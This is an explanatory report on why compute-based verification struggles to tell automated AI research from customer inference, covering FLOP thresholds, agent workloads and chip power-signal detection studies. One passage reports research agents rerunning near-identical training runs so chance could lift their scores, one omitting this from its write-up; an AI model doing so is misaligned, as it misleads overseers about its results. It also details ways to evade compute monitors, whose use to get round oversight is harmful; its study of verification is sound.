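# Why automated AI research running on inference compute resists compute-based verification

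## Automated AI research and the checking of compute

In automated AI research, AI agents do most or all of the work of proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging results. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a command line. Compute-based verification means observing a company's or state's chips, its data centres and what runs on them to check whether it complies with a rule on AI. Most proposals for such checks date from a time when governments were worried about the training of very large models. Research agents mostly use inference, the same kind of computation that answers customers' questions, and it is unclear how many of the proposed checks still work on them.

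In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies (the firms that build the most capable models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing it, without naming any particular tool. An agreement on pace would need some way for each side to check on the other, and most people have looked first at compute.

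### Models, chips and instances

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the code that applies them to text. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training is computation that changes the weights. In the basic form of training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and a program measures the error, calculates how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Inference is computation that runs the model with fixed weights to produce output. The model takes in the text so far, produces one more token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

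Modern training involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to solve problems, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the recorded attempts, called rollouts, is inference, and only the weight update afterwards is training.

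Both kinds of computation run on the same sort of chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a similar accelerator, which can do on the order of 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations a second. The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so operators split the weights across several chips connected by very fast links. A rack is a cabinet of chips with their power supply and cooling. One common design from the chipmaker Nvidia links 72 chips so closely that software can treat them almost as one. A cluster is many racks on a shared network, and a data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters. Serving hardware means chips and racks set up to run inference for many users at once.

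An instance is one running copy of a model, working on one task or conversation. The word "copy" is slightly loose, because a group of chips loads the weights once and then handles many conversations in parallel, keeping a separate short-term memory for each. To run a thousand more instances, the operator loads the same weights onto more chips, without further training. A company that has finished one capable model can therefore put thousands of instances to work as soon as it has the chips. Instances may serve customers (external inference) or the company itself (internal inference), which includes rollouts and evaluations of new models as well as research agents.

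### How far automated research has come

A research agent works in a loop. It reads the existing code and results, decides on a change, writes a test, submits it to the cluster, reads the new results and decides what to do next. The agent's own part in that loop is all inference. The test may well be a small training run, and the compute used for such tests is experiment compute.

Definitions of automated AI research vary. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research. By that definition, automation began some time ago. It is harder to say whether agents do most or all of the work, and the workshop's experts disagreed about how far and how fast automation would go. They also doubted that new data would resolve the disagreement,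 because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May. Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling of performance in a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 in compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

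OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had supplied the smaller share. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In late November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported newer company figures showing that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and that top researchers ran up as much as $23,000 a day in agent use. The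 same agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software.

AI agents have done worse on outside tests of the whole job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI. An agent gets a problem that human researchers solved in a recent paper the model has never seen, and Epoch compares the agent's gains with the paper's. The first round used the paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique by which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cut them off from the internet and asked for a new training method that would beat a strong baseline.

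Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and at similar running times it achieved only 15%. Both agents had repeated near-identical training runs, so that chance alone could produce a better score. Fable 5 mentioned this in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in their training data still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that implementing ideas is a bottleneck as well as coming up with them. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast.

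*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reached a similar result with a different method. The researchers took two unpublished conference submissions and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the same research questions. The agents completed all the engineering unaided but made no substantial progress on the questions.

The best model now chooses experiments better than human experts do. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) isolates this skill by having the tested model design experiments on a fixed problem while a separate agent, the same for every contestant, writes the code. The score is a compute multiplier, so a researcher who matches the human expert with half the experiment compute scores 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a wide margin of error (1.15 to 4.37), and since December 2025 the multiplier for frontier models has doubled about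 every three months. This is compatible with the InnovationEval result, because that test also required the agent to come up with a method and build it. But if the trend holds, a negative result from October 2026 may soon be out of date.

In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no clear acceleration in the public record of algorithmic improvements across seven well-documented problems (*How much has discovery accelerated?*, 2026). In November, it published an assessment of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment found that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the earlier rate (somewhere between 1.3 and 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase. The two findings are consistent if the gains appear inside companies before they appear in public,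 the possibility that most concerned Toner and colleagues. They describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems are put to use.

By the strict definition, automated AI research had not arrived by December 2026, because people still chose the problems and judged the results. But agents were already working more hours than people in OpenAI's research organisation, and agents work by running inference, so the difficulty for inspectors begins before research is fully automated.

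### Why governments look to compute

Most inputs to AI research are hard for outsiders to track or control. Data and algorithms can cross a border in seconds, but chips have to be made, shipped, installed and powered. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes its case for compute on this basis, since frontier AI needs a great deal of compute and the large sites that supply it are easier to detect than data or algorithms. Inspectors can count chips and measure what they are capable of, and governments can withhold them. One company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

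Frontier work is even harder to conceal because it costs so much. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A government can also learn about a competitor from the size of its data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

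*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten verification methods based on these facts. A state can use five without anyone's permission: infrared satellite images that pick up waste heat, power consumption data, customs records, financial intelligence and tips from insiders. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the other side's consent. The other two, location tracking and automatic reports from the chips themselves, need rules about how manufacturers design the hardware. None is foolproof, because an operator can bury a data centre, put it inside a power plant or use older chips. Wasil and colleagues hope that the methods will cover one another's gaps.

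Interest in such methods now extends to automated research. IFP, a US think tank that examined the July statement claim by claim, found some empirical support for the view that full automation is close. It recommends a public-private consortium to build verification technology and wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other country's cooperation.

### What a training threshold catches

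All ten methods that Wasil and colleagues describe are meant to detect either a data centre or a training run that breaks the rules. The focus on training goes back to the first detailed proposals. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed verifying rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips. The UN board's brief also targets training, with developers notifying a government or an international body before they train a highly capable model. This focus was sensible at the time because a much more capable model generally required a much larger training run, and a large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

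The usual form of the rule is a threshold in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP of training. Suppose that a treaty requires a licence above that figure. A common rule of thumb says that training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text needs

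6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

and its developer must apply for a licence. The inspector can come at the same number from the hardware. A chip that peaks at 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of its peak does 4 × 10¹⁴. Ten thousand such chips reach the threshold in 29 days, while a hundred would take about eight years. Knowing only how many chips a site has, the inspector can tell which sites to watch and which to leave alone.

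The finished model can then be used to do research. Inference takes about two operations per weight per token, or 2 × 10¹¹ for each token this model writes. Ten thousand instances, each writing 50 tokens a second continuously for a year, would use about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Processing the text that the agents read adds to this total and might push it over the threshold, but the threshold does not apply to this computation because none of it changes the model's weights. Compute capacity is also becoming a poorer guide to how many agents a country can run. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

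IFP's idea of pacing has the same problem. It would encourage companies to move compute from dangerous activities to safety research, or to inference and new applications, once research automation crossed some risk threshold. But research agents also run on inference, so an inspector who saw inference rise at a data centre could not tell whether the company had complied or had assigned more agents to work on its next model.

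A rival state would want to know whether a laboratory's chips were serving customers or doing AI research, because a competitor that had quietly begun running automated research could open a lead in cyber operations or military planning before anyone outside had time to respond. The state could use chip counts and heat signatures to locate the large sites and estimate their capacity, and a compute threshold might still catch a very large training run at the end of the process. If the concern is the months of inference before that run, inspectors need a way to distinguish chips serving customers from chips working for the laboratory.

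## Why the purpose of inference leaves no mark on the computation

A laboratory's research agents and its customers' agents do most of their work the same way. Tracking which chips one research agent uses at each step over a day helps to show this.

### A research agent's working day

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to find out whether a small model learns to program faster when its training data comes in a different order. The agent's software first sends the agent's underlying model the instructions, the relevant code and the results of earlier tests. The average coding-agent request has around 25,000 input tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). In the first stage of inference, called prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel and store intermediate results for every token. In the second stage, called decoding, they produce one token at a time,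 reading the stored results each time, as the agent thinks through the options and proposes two orderings to compare.

Next the agent writes the code for the comparison. This takes more inference, while the tools that save the files and check for errors run on ordinary processors, not AI chips. The agent then launches the test with a one-line command. The command takes only a few dozen tokens, but it starts two training runs on other chips, which count as experiment compute. The runs may take hours, during which the agent writes little and occasionally checks the error curves for problems. OpenAI's agents already succeed at 79% of such training-run checks, as Udinmwen reported.

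After the training runs, a test program has the two new models answer several thousand programming questions. This workload is also inference, but it counts as experiment compute because it is part of the experiment. The agent then reads the scores, judges whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, writes a note and proposes the next test, all of which is inference on the same chips as in the morning.

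A customer's agent that repairs an online shop's software works in much the same way as the research agent. It reads code, proposes and writes a fix, runs the shop's tests on ordinary processors and judges the results. Unlike the research agent, it launches no training runs. This difference matters if the inspector can see the chips that run the laboratory's experiments. On the serving hardware, however, both agents' work consists of prefill and decoding.

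### How many racks the agents need

The amount of hardware does not separate them either. To find how many racks a workforce of agents occupies, divide the text they write each second by the text that one rack can write each second:

racks = instances × tokens per second per instance ÷ tokens per second per rack

Epoch AI has estimated the figures for the right-hand side. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 27,000 GB200 and 21,000 GB300 racks, each with 72 chips. Epoch calculated how much text they could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, at no less than 35 tokens a second for each user. It then adjusted this theoretical estimate using 111 measured runs of a closely related model. The racks could produce 20 billion output tokens a second in total if each request has 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion at 25,000 tokens and 500 million at 128,000. Long inputs reduce output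 largely because the chips must reread the stored results for the entire input for every new token. The average output per rack is about 417,000, 125,000 and 10,400 tokens a second, respectively.

For ten thousand research agents with typical coding requests, the sum is

10,000 × 35 ÷ 125,000 = 2.8 racks,

so three racks, or 216 chips, would do. If the agents keep very long histories in view, at 128,000 tokens, it is

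10,000 × 35 ÷ 10,400 ≈ 34 racks,

or about 2,400 chips. These are rough numbers. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is considerably smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a larger model would need more racks. Agents that spend half their time waiting for tools and experiments would need fewer.

If ten thousand coding agents run by customers replaced the researchers, writing at the same speed and sending requests of the same length, the answer would again be three racks or 34. The formula has no term for the subject of the text or for who reads it. Research agents may carry longer histories on average than customers' agents, but customers' coding sessions can also run to several hundred thousand tokens, so a long history is weak evidence of research.

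Ten thousand agents writing around the clock produce about 30 billion tokens a day, which is not large compared with commercial demand. Some of Apple's engineers may reportedly use up to $300 of tokens a day, which Epoch AI converts to about 5 million output tokens at the prices of one leading model. Six thousand engineers using that many tokens would match the research agents. Meta's 85,000 employees, at roughly a million output tokens each per day, would produce nearly three times as much as the agents.

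Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers, counting only tasks that AI can already do. The estimate compares the tokens OpenAI's models could process in a day with the tokens a person processes when reading, thinking and writing. If OpenAI moved one per cent of that capacity from customers to its own research, the research would gain about 70,000 digital workers without any new chips.

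### Four properties that are easy to confuse

An inspector can tell a computation's workload type from its arithmetic, its memory use and the communication between chips. With enough access, the inspector can also compare the model's weights in memory with a list. Account and billing records show who the user is. But the computation's purpose depends on what people or programs do with the output after it leaves the chips.

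Whether a rule about research applies to a computation depends on the computation's purpose. An inspector who cannot observe that purpose will be tempted to rely on one of the other three instead. The cases below show how each can fail.

| Case | Workload type | Model | User | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up does AI research through a public interface | Inference | Released | Customer | AI research |
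| A laboratory employee drafts an email | Inference | Released or internal | Laboratory | Office work |
| A laboratory generates synthetic training data | Inference | Released or internal | Laboratory | Training a later model |
| An agent does safety research | Inference, with experiments elsewhere | Released or internal | Laboratory | AI research that a rule may want to allow |
| A contractor buys model output and returns it to the laboratory | Inference | Released | Customer | The laboratory's research |

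A limit on a laboratory's internal inference would count the employee's email but not the start-up's inference. The laboratory could also easily evade the limit by using a contractor. For example, a data company could buy access at the normal price, have the model write and check a million solutions to programming problems, and sell the best ones to the laboratory. The billing records would correctly list all of this as external inference.

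Synthetic data is training text written by a model. If a model writes ten million worked solutions to school mathematics problems, an inspector can't tell from the hardware or the text whether it is producing training data or running a tutoring service. Whether producing such data counts as AI research is debatable, since nobody is proposing or testing ideas. But the next model may depend on the data, so anyone writing a rule to slow that model would have to decide whether the rule should cover it.

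In safety research, even the purpose may be hard to determine. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. It would use the same model and run the same kind of experiments for the same user. An agent looking for better ways to supervise other models may find one that also makes them more capable, and even a complete record of its work would then not be enough to decide whether a safety exemption should cover it.

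### How rollouts blur training and inference

Even the workload type is less definite than it looks in the table. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate the rollouts are often separate from those that adjust the weights, and the operator loads the new weights onto the rollout chips after each round. The rollout chips run inference, the same kind of computation as chips that serve customers, but they are also part of a training run because the training could not happen without their output.

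This matters for any rule that counts training compute. If rollouts take up nine-tenths of the chip time in a run, an inspector who counts only the weight updates records a tenth of it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) anticipated that training compute could come to consist mainly of inference for synthetic data. They noted that limiting communication between groups of chips, one of the checks they found most promising, would not prevent such inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a later draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, draws on the same physical difference, observing that training needs much higher bandwidth than inference with the algorithms of 2025. It leaves open how difficult monitoring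 inference would be.

A record of inference can also become training data long after the computation ends. When a research agent speeds up a piece of training code, it leaves a transcript of the attempt and a measurement of how well it worked, and a developer can use both in reinforcement learning. A company may do the same with a customer's session if its terms permit. An inspector present during the computation could not have known whether the record would be used for training, because the company may not yet have decided.

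### Counting inference as well as training

If inspectors cannot see what inference is for, a government might prefer a rule that counts all of it. But *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the compute thresholds now in use and finds that they attach obligations only to training.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains why this leaves a gap and why it is hard to close. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it write out more reasoning before it replies. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with

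10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP,

or close to 10²⁷. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵, so the model would have stayed well below it.

A government could add inference to the total, but Ord objects that this would change what the threshold is for. Existing thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". With inference included, the same model would fall below the threshold when it answered a short question and above it when it worked on a problem for a week. Regulators still couldn't tell from the new total what the inference was for, because a customer's week of hard mathematics would count the same as a week of research on the laboratory's next model.

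Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow of MIRI's Technical Governance Team writing in his own name, replied to Ord in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). He examined whether MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would survive Ord's argument, by comparing public test scores of models with different amounts of training and inference. On a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP scored 70% using about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with around 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He estimates that each tenfold reduction in training compute requires 1.4 tenfold increases in inference, although the two token counts imply a figure closer to 1.2.

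The figure of 1.4 is almost exactly the reciprocal of Ord's rule of thumb, so Ord and Ruiloba Portilla largely agree on the exchange rate but disagree about how far it holds. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stop rising beyond a certain number of tokens in every period he examined, and that models with more training do better at any given amount of inference. He therefore thinks an increase from 10²⁴ to the equivalent of 10²⁷ is less likely than Ord feared. Ord had acknowledged such plateaus but expected laboratories to move them to higher token counts, and in Ruiloba Portilla's data the useful number of tokens has generally grown.

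The reply is persuasive for a single model that thinks longer about a single question, but it applies less well to a research workforce. Ruiloba Portilla notes that his data do not capture repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a filter keeps the good ones. Ten thousand agents trying different ideas and keeping those that pass a test are much closer to repeated sampling than to one model thinking longer. We can't infer from the plateau for one benchmark run where such a group would plateau, or whether it would.

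Ord also considered what happens if laboratories use the extra inference inside training. His example was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look several moves ahead. This gave much better play than the network alone but took much more computation. Training taught the network to predict the search's choices directly, and the improved network then guided the next round of search. After three days, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Ord thought language models might improve in the same way, with long reasoning in place of the search, though he stressed that nobody knew whether it would work.

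Public data cannot show whether laboratories run such a loop, but Ruiloba Portilla concedes that the conditions for it are in place, because developers are making models smaller relative to their training budgets and the cost of inference is falling fast. His median estimate is that the cost of running a standard set of tests falls 73-fold per year, but his alternative calculations range from 27-fold to about 32,000-fold, so only the direction of the change is well established. Much of the computation in such a loop could be inference, which a training threshold would not count.

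### The argument and the objections to it

The difficulty for inspectors can now be put as an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Research agents run as inference.
2. They can use the same models, software and chips as customers.
3. Compute-based checks observe the computation and not the use of its output.
4. Compute-based checks alone therefore cannot identify research.

Research agents, as developers build them today, run as inference. An agent keeps its notes as text, and its weights stay fixed while it works. If developers learned to let a model keep learning during a task by changing its weights, research would involve training throughout, and inspectors could look for that.

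A more pressing objection is that the agents are only part of the research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which AI research is automated by the end of 2027. In it, a leading company runs about a million very fast research agents on 6% of its compute and sets aside 35% for experiments. An inspector might be able to recognise the experiments even without recognising the agents. This does not refute the claim about agents, but it could make it much less important, depending on how much experimenting the research needs.

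**Research agents can use the models customers use.** This too is an empirical claim, and a company's preferences count against it. The company would probably want its best model to do its research, and that model may be unreleased. An inspector who could identify the weights would then have a sign of internal work, even if the type of workload revealed nothing.

An agreement could go further and separate research from other inference by allowing chips to run only approved models, ones unable to do the forbidden work. Scher (2026) includes this among 28 possible ways to verify limits on research in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. To make a model qualify, developers can remove knowledge from it, train it to refuse, or test that it fails at research, but Scher considers none of these methods robust at present. He also mentions a rule that code may make up at most 5% of a model's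 training data, which would presumably ruin the model for the many customers who pay for programming. If the list does admit a model capable of research, inspectors must still show that nobody is using it for research, which is the problem the list was meant to solve.

Checks on compute observe the computation, though this depends partly on what counts as a check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what cloud companies and inspectors can already collect. Companies have records of chip types, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth. Software can use such measurements to recognise training, and power meters can reveal a large cluster. None of these measurements shows what happens to the output after it leaves the building. Companies can ask about purpose when they check a customer's identity, but the answer is the customer's own statement.

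There is a good technical reason to expect the measurements to be blind to subject matter. Epoch AI's model of inference gives the arithmetic for each token as

operations = 2 × active weights + 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers.

A model's active weights are those it uses for a given token. Kimi K2.6 has about 32 billion, so multiplying by them takes about 64 billion operations per token. The remaining operations are for attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones. The developer fixes the sizes of the keys and values and the numbers of heads and layers when designing the model, so only the context length varies once the model is running. A question about football and a question about training algorithms therefore take the same amount of arithmetic if they and their answers are equally long. The computations can still differ in other ways, because models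 like Kimi K2.6 send different tokens through different subsets of their weights, and a sufficiently fine sensor might detect some of that.

Scher and Thiergart make the same point when discussing a proposal to give inspectors temporary access to a data centre's code. The inspectors would record power draw, network activity and similar signals while a known model ran on harmless inputs. Later they would check, without seeing the code, that the signals still matched. Scher and Thiergart expect that a model answering questions about sports "will look very similar" to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. They see this as an advantage because a state could let inspectors watch the harmless work and keep its sensitive work private. But a laboratory could use the same privacy to conceal research. This is a prediction, not a measurement, so experiments are needed to establish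 how well classifiers do in practice.

The best objection is that inspectors could measure more than power and bandwidth. The prompts and answers pass through the same machines, and inspectors could use software to check them. An agent working on training code will produce a lot of text about it. Scher and Thiergart propose classifiers that examine inputs and outputs and report only whether the content is permitted. They point out that such a classifier could miss most violating queries and still be useful, because a serious violation would involve many queries and finding one would be enough. Scher suggests using the method to look for forbidden research.

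If compute-based verification includes reading the text, it observes more than the computation, but the text does not always reveal the purpose. A student, a customer and a laboratory's agent might all ask for the same improvement to a training program, and the mathematics solutions that a laboratory wants as synthetic data need not mention AI. Scher also expects that building the classifier will be much easier than proving to outsiders that every piece of inference went through it.

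**If the three premises hold, compute-based checks alone cannot identify research.** The word "alone" matters because an opponent could accept all three premises and still propose subtracting the inference a laboratory sold to customers from its total, then treating the remainder as internal. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends a similar comparison, because a rise in internal inference relative to external would suggest more automated research, while growth in both might only mean that the company was doing well. Companies already track their compute closely for cost and planning, so the figures should exist. The main difficulty, according to the paper, is deciding whether each use counts as internal or external.

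Subtracting sales from total inference would provide real evidence, and a laboratory whose internal share rose from a tenth to a half would need to explain the increase. But the sales figure comes from the company's books, not its chips, so the inspector would have to audit the books too. The contractor's purchases would still be wrongly counted as sales, and the internal remainder would include the emails and the safety research.

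For many other uses of AI, an inspector could wait for visible results outside the data centre. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state with much better models than it admits to would often reveal them through their economic or military effects. But they name cyber operations and AI development as two uses that may be difficult to detect this way.

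## What can be read from a single chip

Three studies in 2026 measured how well an inspector can recognise training from a chip's power draw and similar signals. They did not test for AI research, but they give an idea of what a sensor on a chip can detect and how large a physical difference it needs to do so.

### How training differs from inference on a chip

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs the model on a batch of text, much as it does in prefill. The backward pass works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and the optimizer update then changes the weights. Inference uses only forward passes.

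The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes six operations per weight per token and inference only two. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that developers can shift the extra energy use around but cannot avoid it without giving up the weight updates. However, an inspector can't apply this ratio directly without knowing how much text the chip processed, because prefilling three times as much text takes about as much arithmetic as training.

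During the optimizer update, the chip reads every weight from memory, adjusts it slightly and writes it back. This moves a lot of data but needs little arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle for much of the time and the power draw briefly drops. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this dip is the most distinctive sign of training.

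Training also uses more memory than inference. With Adam, a common optimizer, the chip typically stores each weight along with its gradient (its contribution to the error), two running averages and a high-precision copy. Training therefore takes about 16 bytes per weight, compared with two for inference at the usual precision, so a model with 10 billion weights needs about 160 gigabytes in training and 20 in inference. Serving software tends to fill the spare memory with stored results from users' conversations, so full memory is weak evidence of training. It can be more informative to measure how quickly memory use grows and when it stops growing.

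Training repeats the three phases at every step, so its power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. When Gargiulo and Kulp trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, one cycle of two forward and backward passes and an update took 1.24 seconds. On serving hardware, power instead varies with the number of active requests, and each new prompt pushes it to 80–90% of the chip's design limit, according to *From Servers to Sites* (2026).

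An inspector needs to watch these patterns over time, because a snapshot can mislead. Rahman and Tajdari calculated how many operations an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, performs per byte of data moved for 286 ways of running inference. In 101 of them (35%), the figure fell within the range for training. Prefill with small language models matched training almost exactly.

### Three experiments on recognising training

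Rahman and Tajdari used the telemetry built into Nvidia GPUs. They read nine counters every second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Reading the counters does not slow the running program. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell training from everything else in 30-second windows of telemetry.

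The classifier labeled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. On undisguised work, it was also at least 99% accurate on each of the nine GPU models when it had learned only from data on the other eight. If the same false-alarm rate held at a site where 10,000 chips only served customers, the classifier would wrongly flag about 300 of them in any half-minute. An inspector could reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold, but the classifier would then miss more training.

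The experiments used at most eight GPUs in one machine and did not include inference for many users at once, which is the normal workload of commercial hardware. The results also depend on the counter readings being genuine, and an operator who controls the machine can forge them unless the hardware prevents it.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the forgery problem by measuring from outside. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights (each recorded ten times in inference and thirty times in training) and 25 non-AI workloads (each recorded ten times). A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was 97% accurate, even for models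 not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

The inference in this study consisted of forward passes over blocks of 512 tokens, without decoding. That makes the test hard in one respect, because training and inference share the forward pass. But serving hardware spends much of its time decoding, and results from one H200 are weak evidence about other chips. An outside probe also requires physical access to the hardware, probably with inspectors permanently on site.

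Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but fitted the detector only to work the operator had declared (prefill, decoding and idling). The detector scored each five-second window by how unusual it looked and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows were unusual. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows. On the test day it caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds.

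The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which would still mean about 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips. Even this figure is uncertain, because the chip was idle for nearly all of those hours. Kimpson tested less than half an hour of decoding, and although it set off no alarms, the true rate for decoding could be as high as six an hour per chip. His model had only 168 million weights. A company that serves many models would have to record every kind of work it does. The inspector must also supervise the recording, because training mixed into it can leave the detector unable to recognize training, without any outward sign.

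Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's method on his own recordings. The version trained to resist disguise flagged none of the ordinary decoding as training, but it flagged all of the ordinary prefill. The plain version flagged only 2.4% of the prefill but missed some of the disguised training. In all three studies, detection mostly still worked when the researchers disguised the training, but Rahman and Tajdari's classifier missed the hardest disguise more than half the time.

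### Research agents and customers' agents

None of this helps distinguish research agents from customers' agents, since neither runs a backward pass or a weight update on the serving hardware. Any difference would have to be in the proportions and timing of prefill and decoding.

Such differences exist between kinds of inference. *AgentPerfBench* (Lau, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared public records of chat and of several kinds of agent. The figures are medians.

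| Workload | Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | Requests per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question to a chatbot | 187 | 299 | 1 |
| Longer chat | 1,291 | 169 | 10 |
| Coding agent | 9,995 | 32 | 85 |
| Agent using a command line | 7,811 | 31 | 61 |
| Agent operating a desktop | 1,399 | 85 | 8 |

Memory speed limits an H100 on work that needs fewer than about 295 operations per byte moved, and arithmetic speed limits it above that. Lau and colleagues put chat at 51 operations per byte and coding agents at 2,366, so a sensor could probably tell a rack full of coding agents from a rack full of chats. But the coding agents in these records were fixing bugs in ordinary open-source software, so arithmetic speed would limit a commercial coding service as well as a laboratory's automated researchers.

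**Context length**, the amount of text a model has in view, is perhaps the most tempting sign of research. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 people used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At the median step, the model had about 119,000 tokens of history in view. The sessions came from daily research on computer systems, some of which was probably AI research by a broad definition, and all of them ran on commercial products as external inference. By contrast, *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports that sessions on a standard bug-fixing test reach only 16,000 to 40,000 tokens.

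Zhu and colleagues explain that gap without assuming that research differs from routine programming. A benchmark task is a single request, while a real project, including a customer's, accumulates history over many requests. Even a real difference in averages would not help an inspector much. Suppose that a tenth of a site's agent sessions are AI research, and that 60% of those but only 40% of customers' sessions exceed some length. Out of 1,000 sessions, an inspector who flagged the long ones would flag 60 research sessions and 360 customers' sessions.

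**Batch size** is the number of requests that a chip processes together. A laboratory could run its agents in larger batches than paying customers would accept, because each agent would only wait a little longer for each token. But batches also grow when many customers are active, so a large batch may only reflect high customer demand. The operator can also put agent and customer requests in the same batch. The chip then reads the weights once and applies them to both in the same operation, so a power sensor gets a single reading for the two combined.

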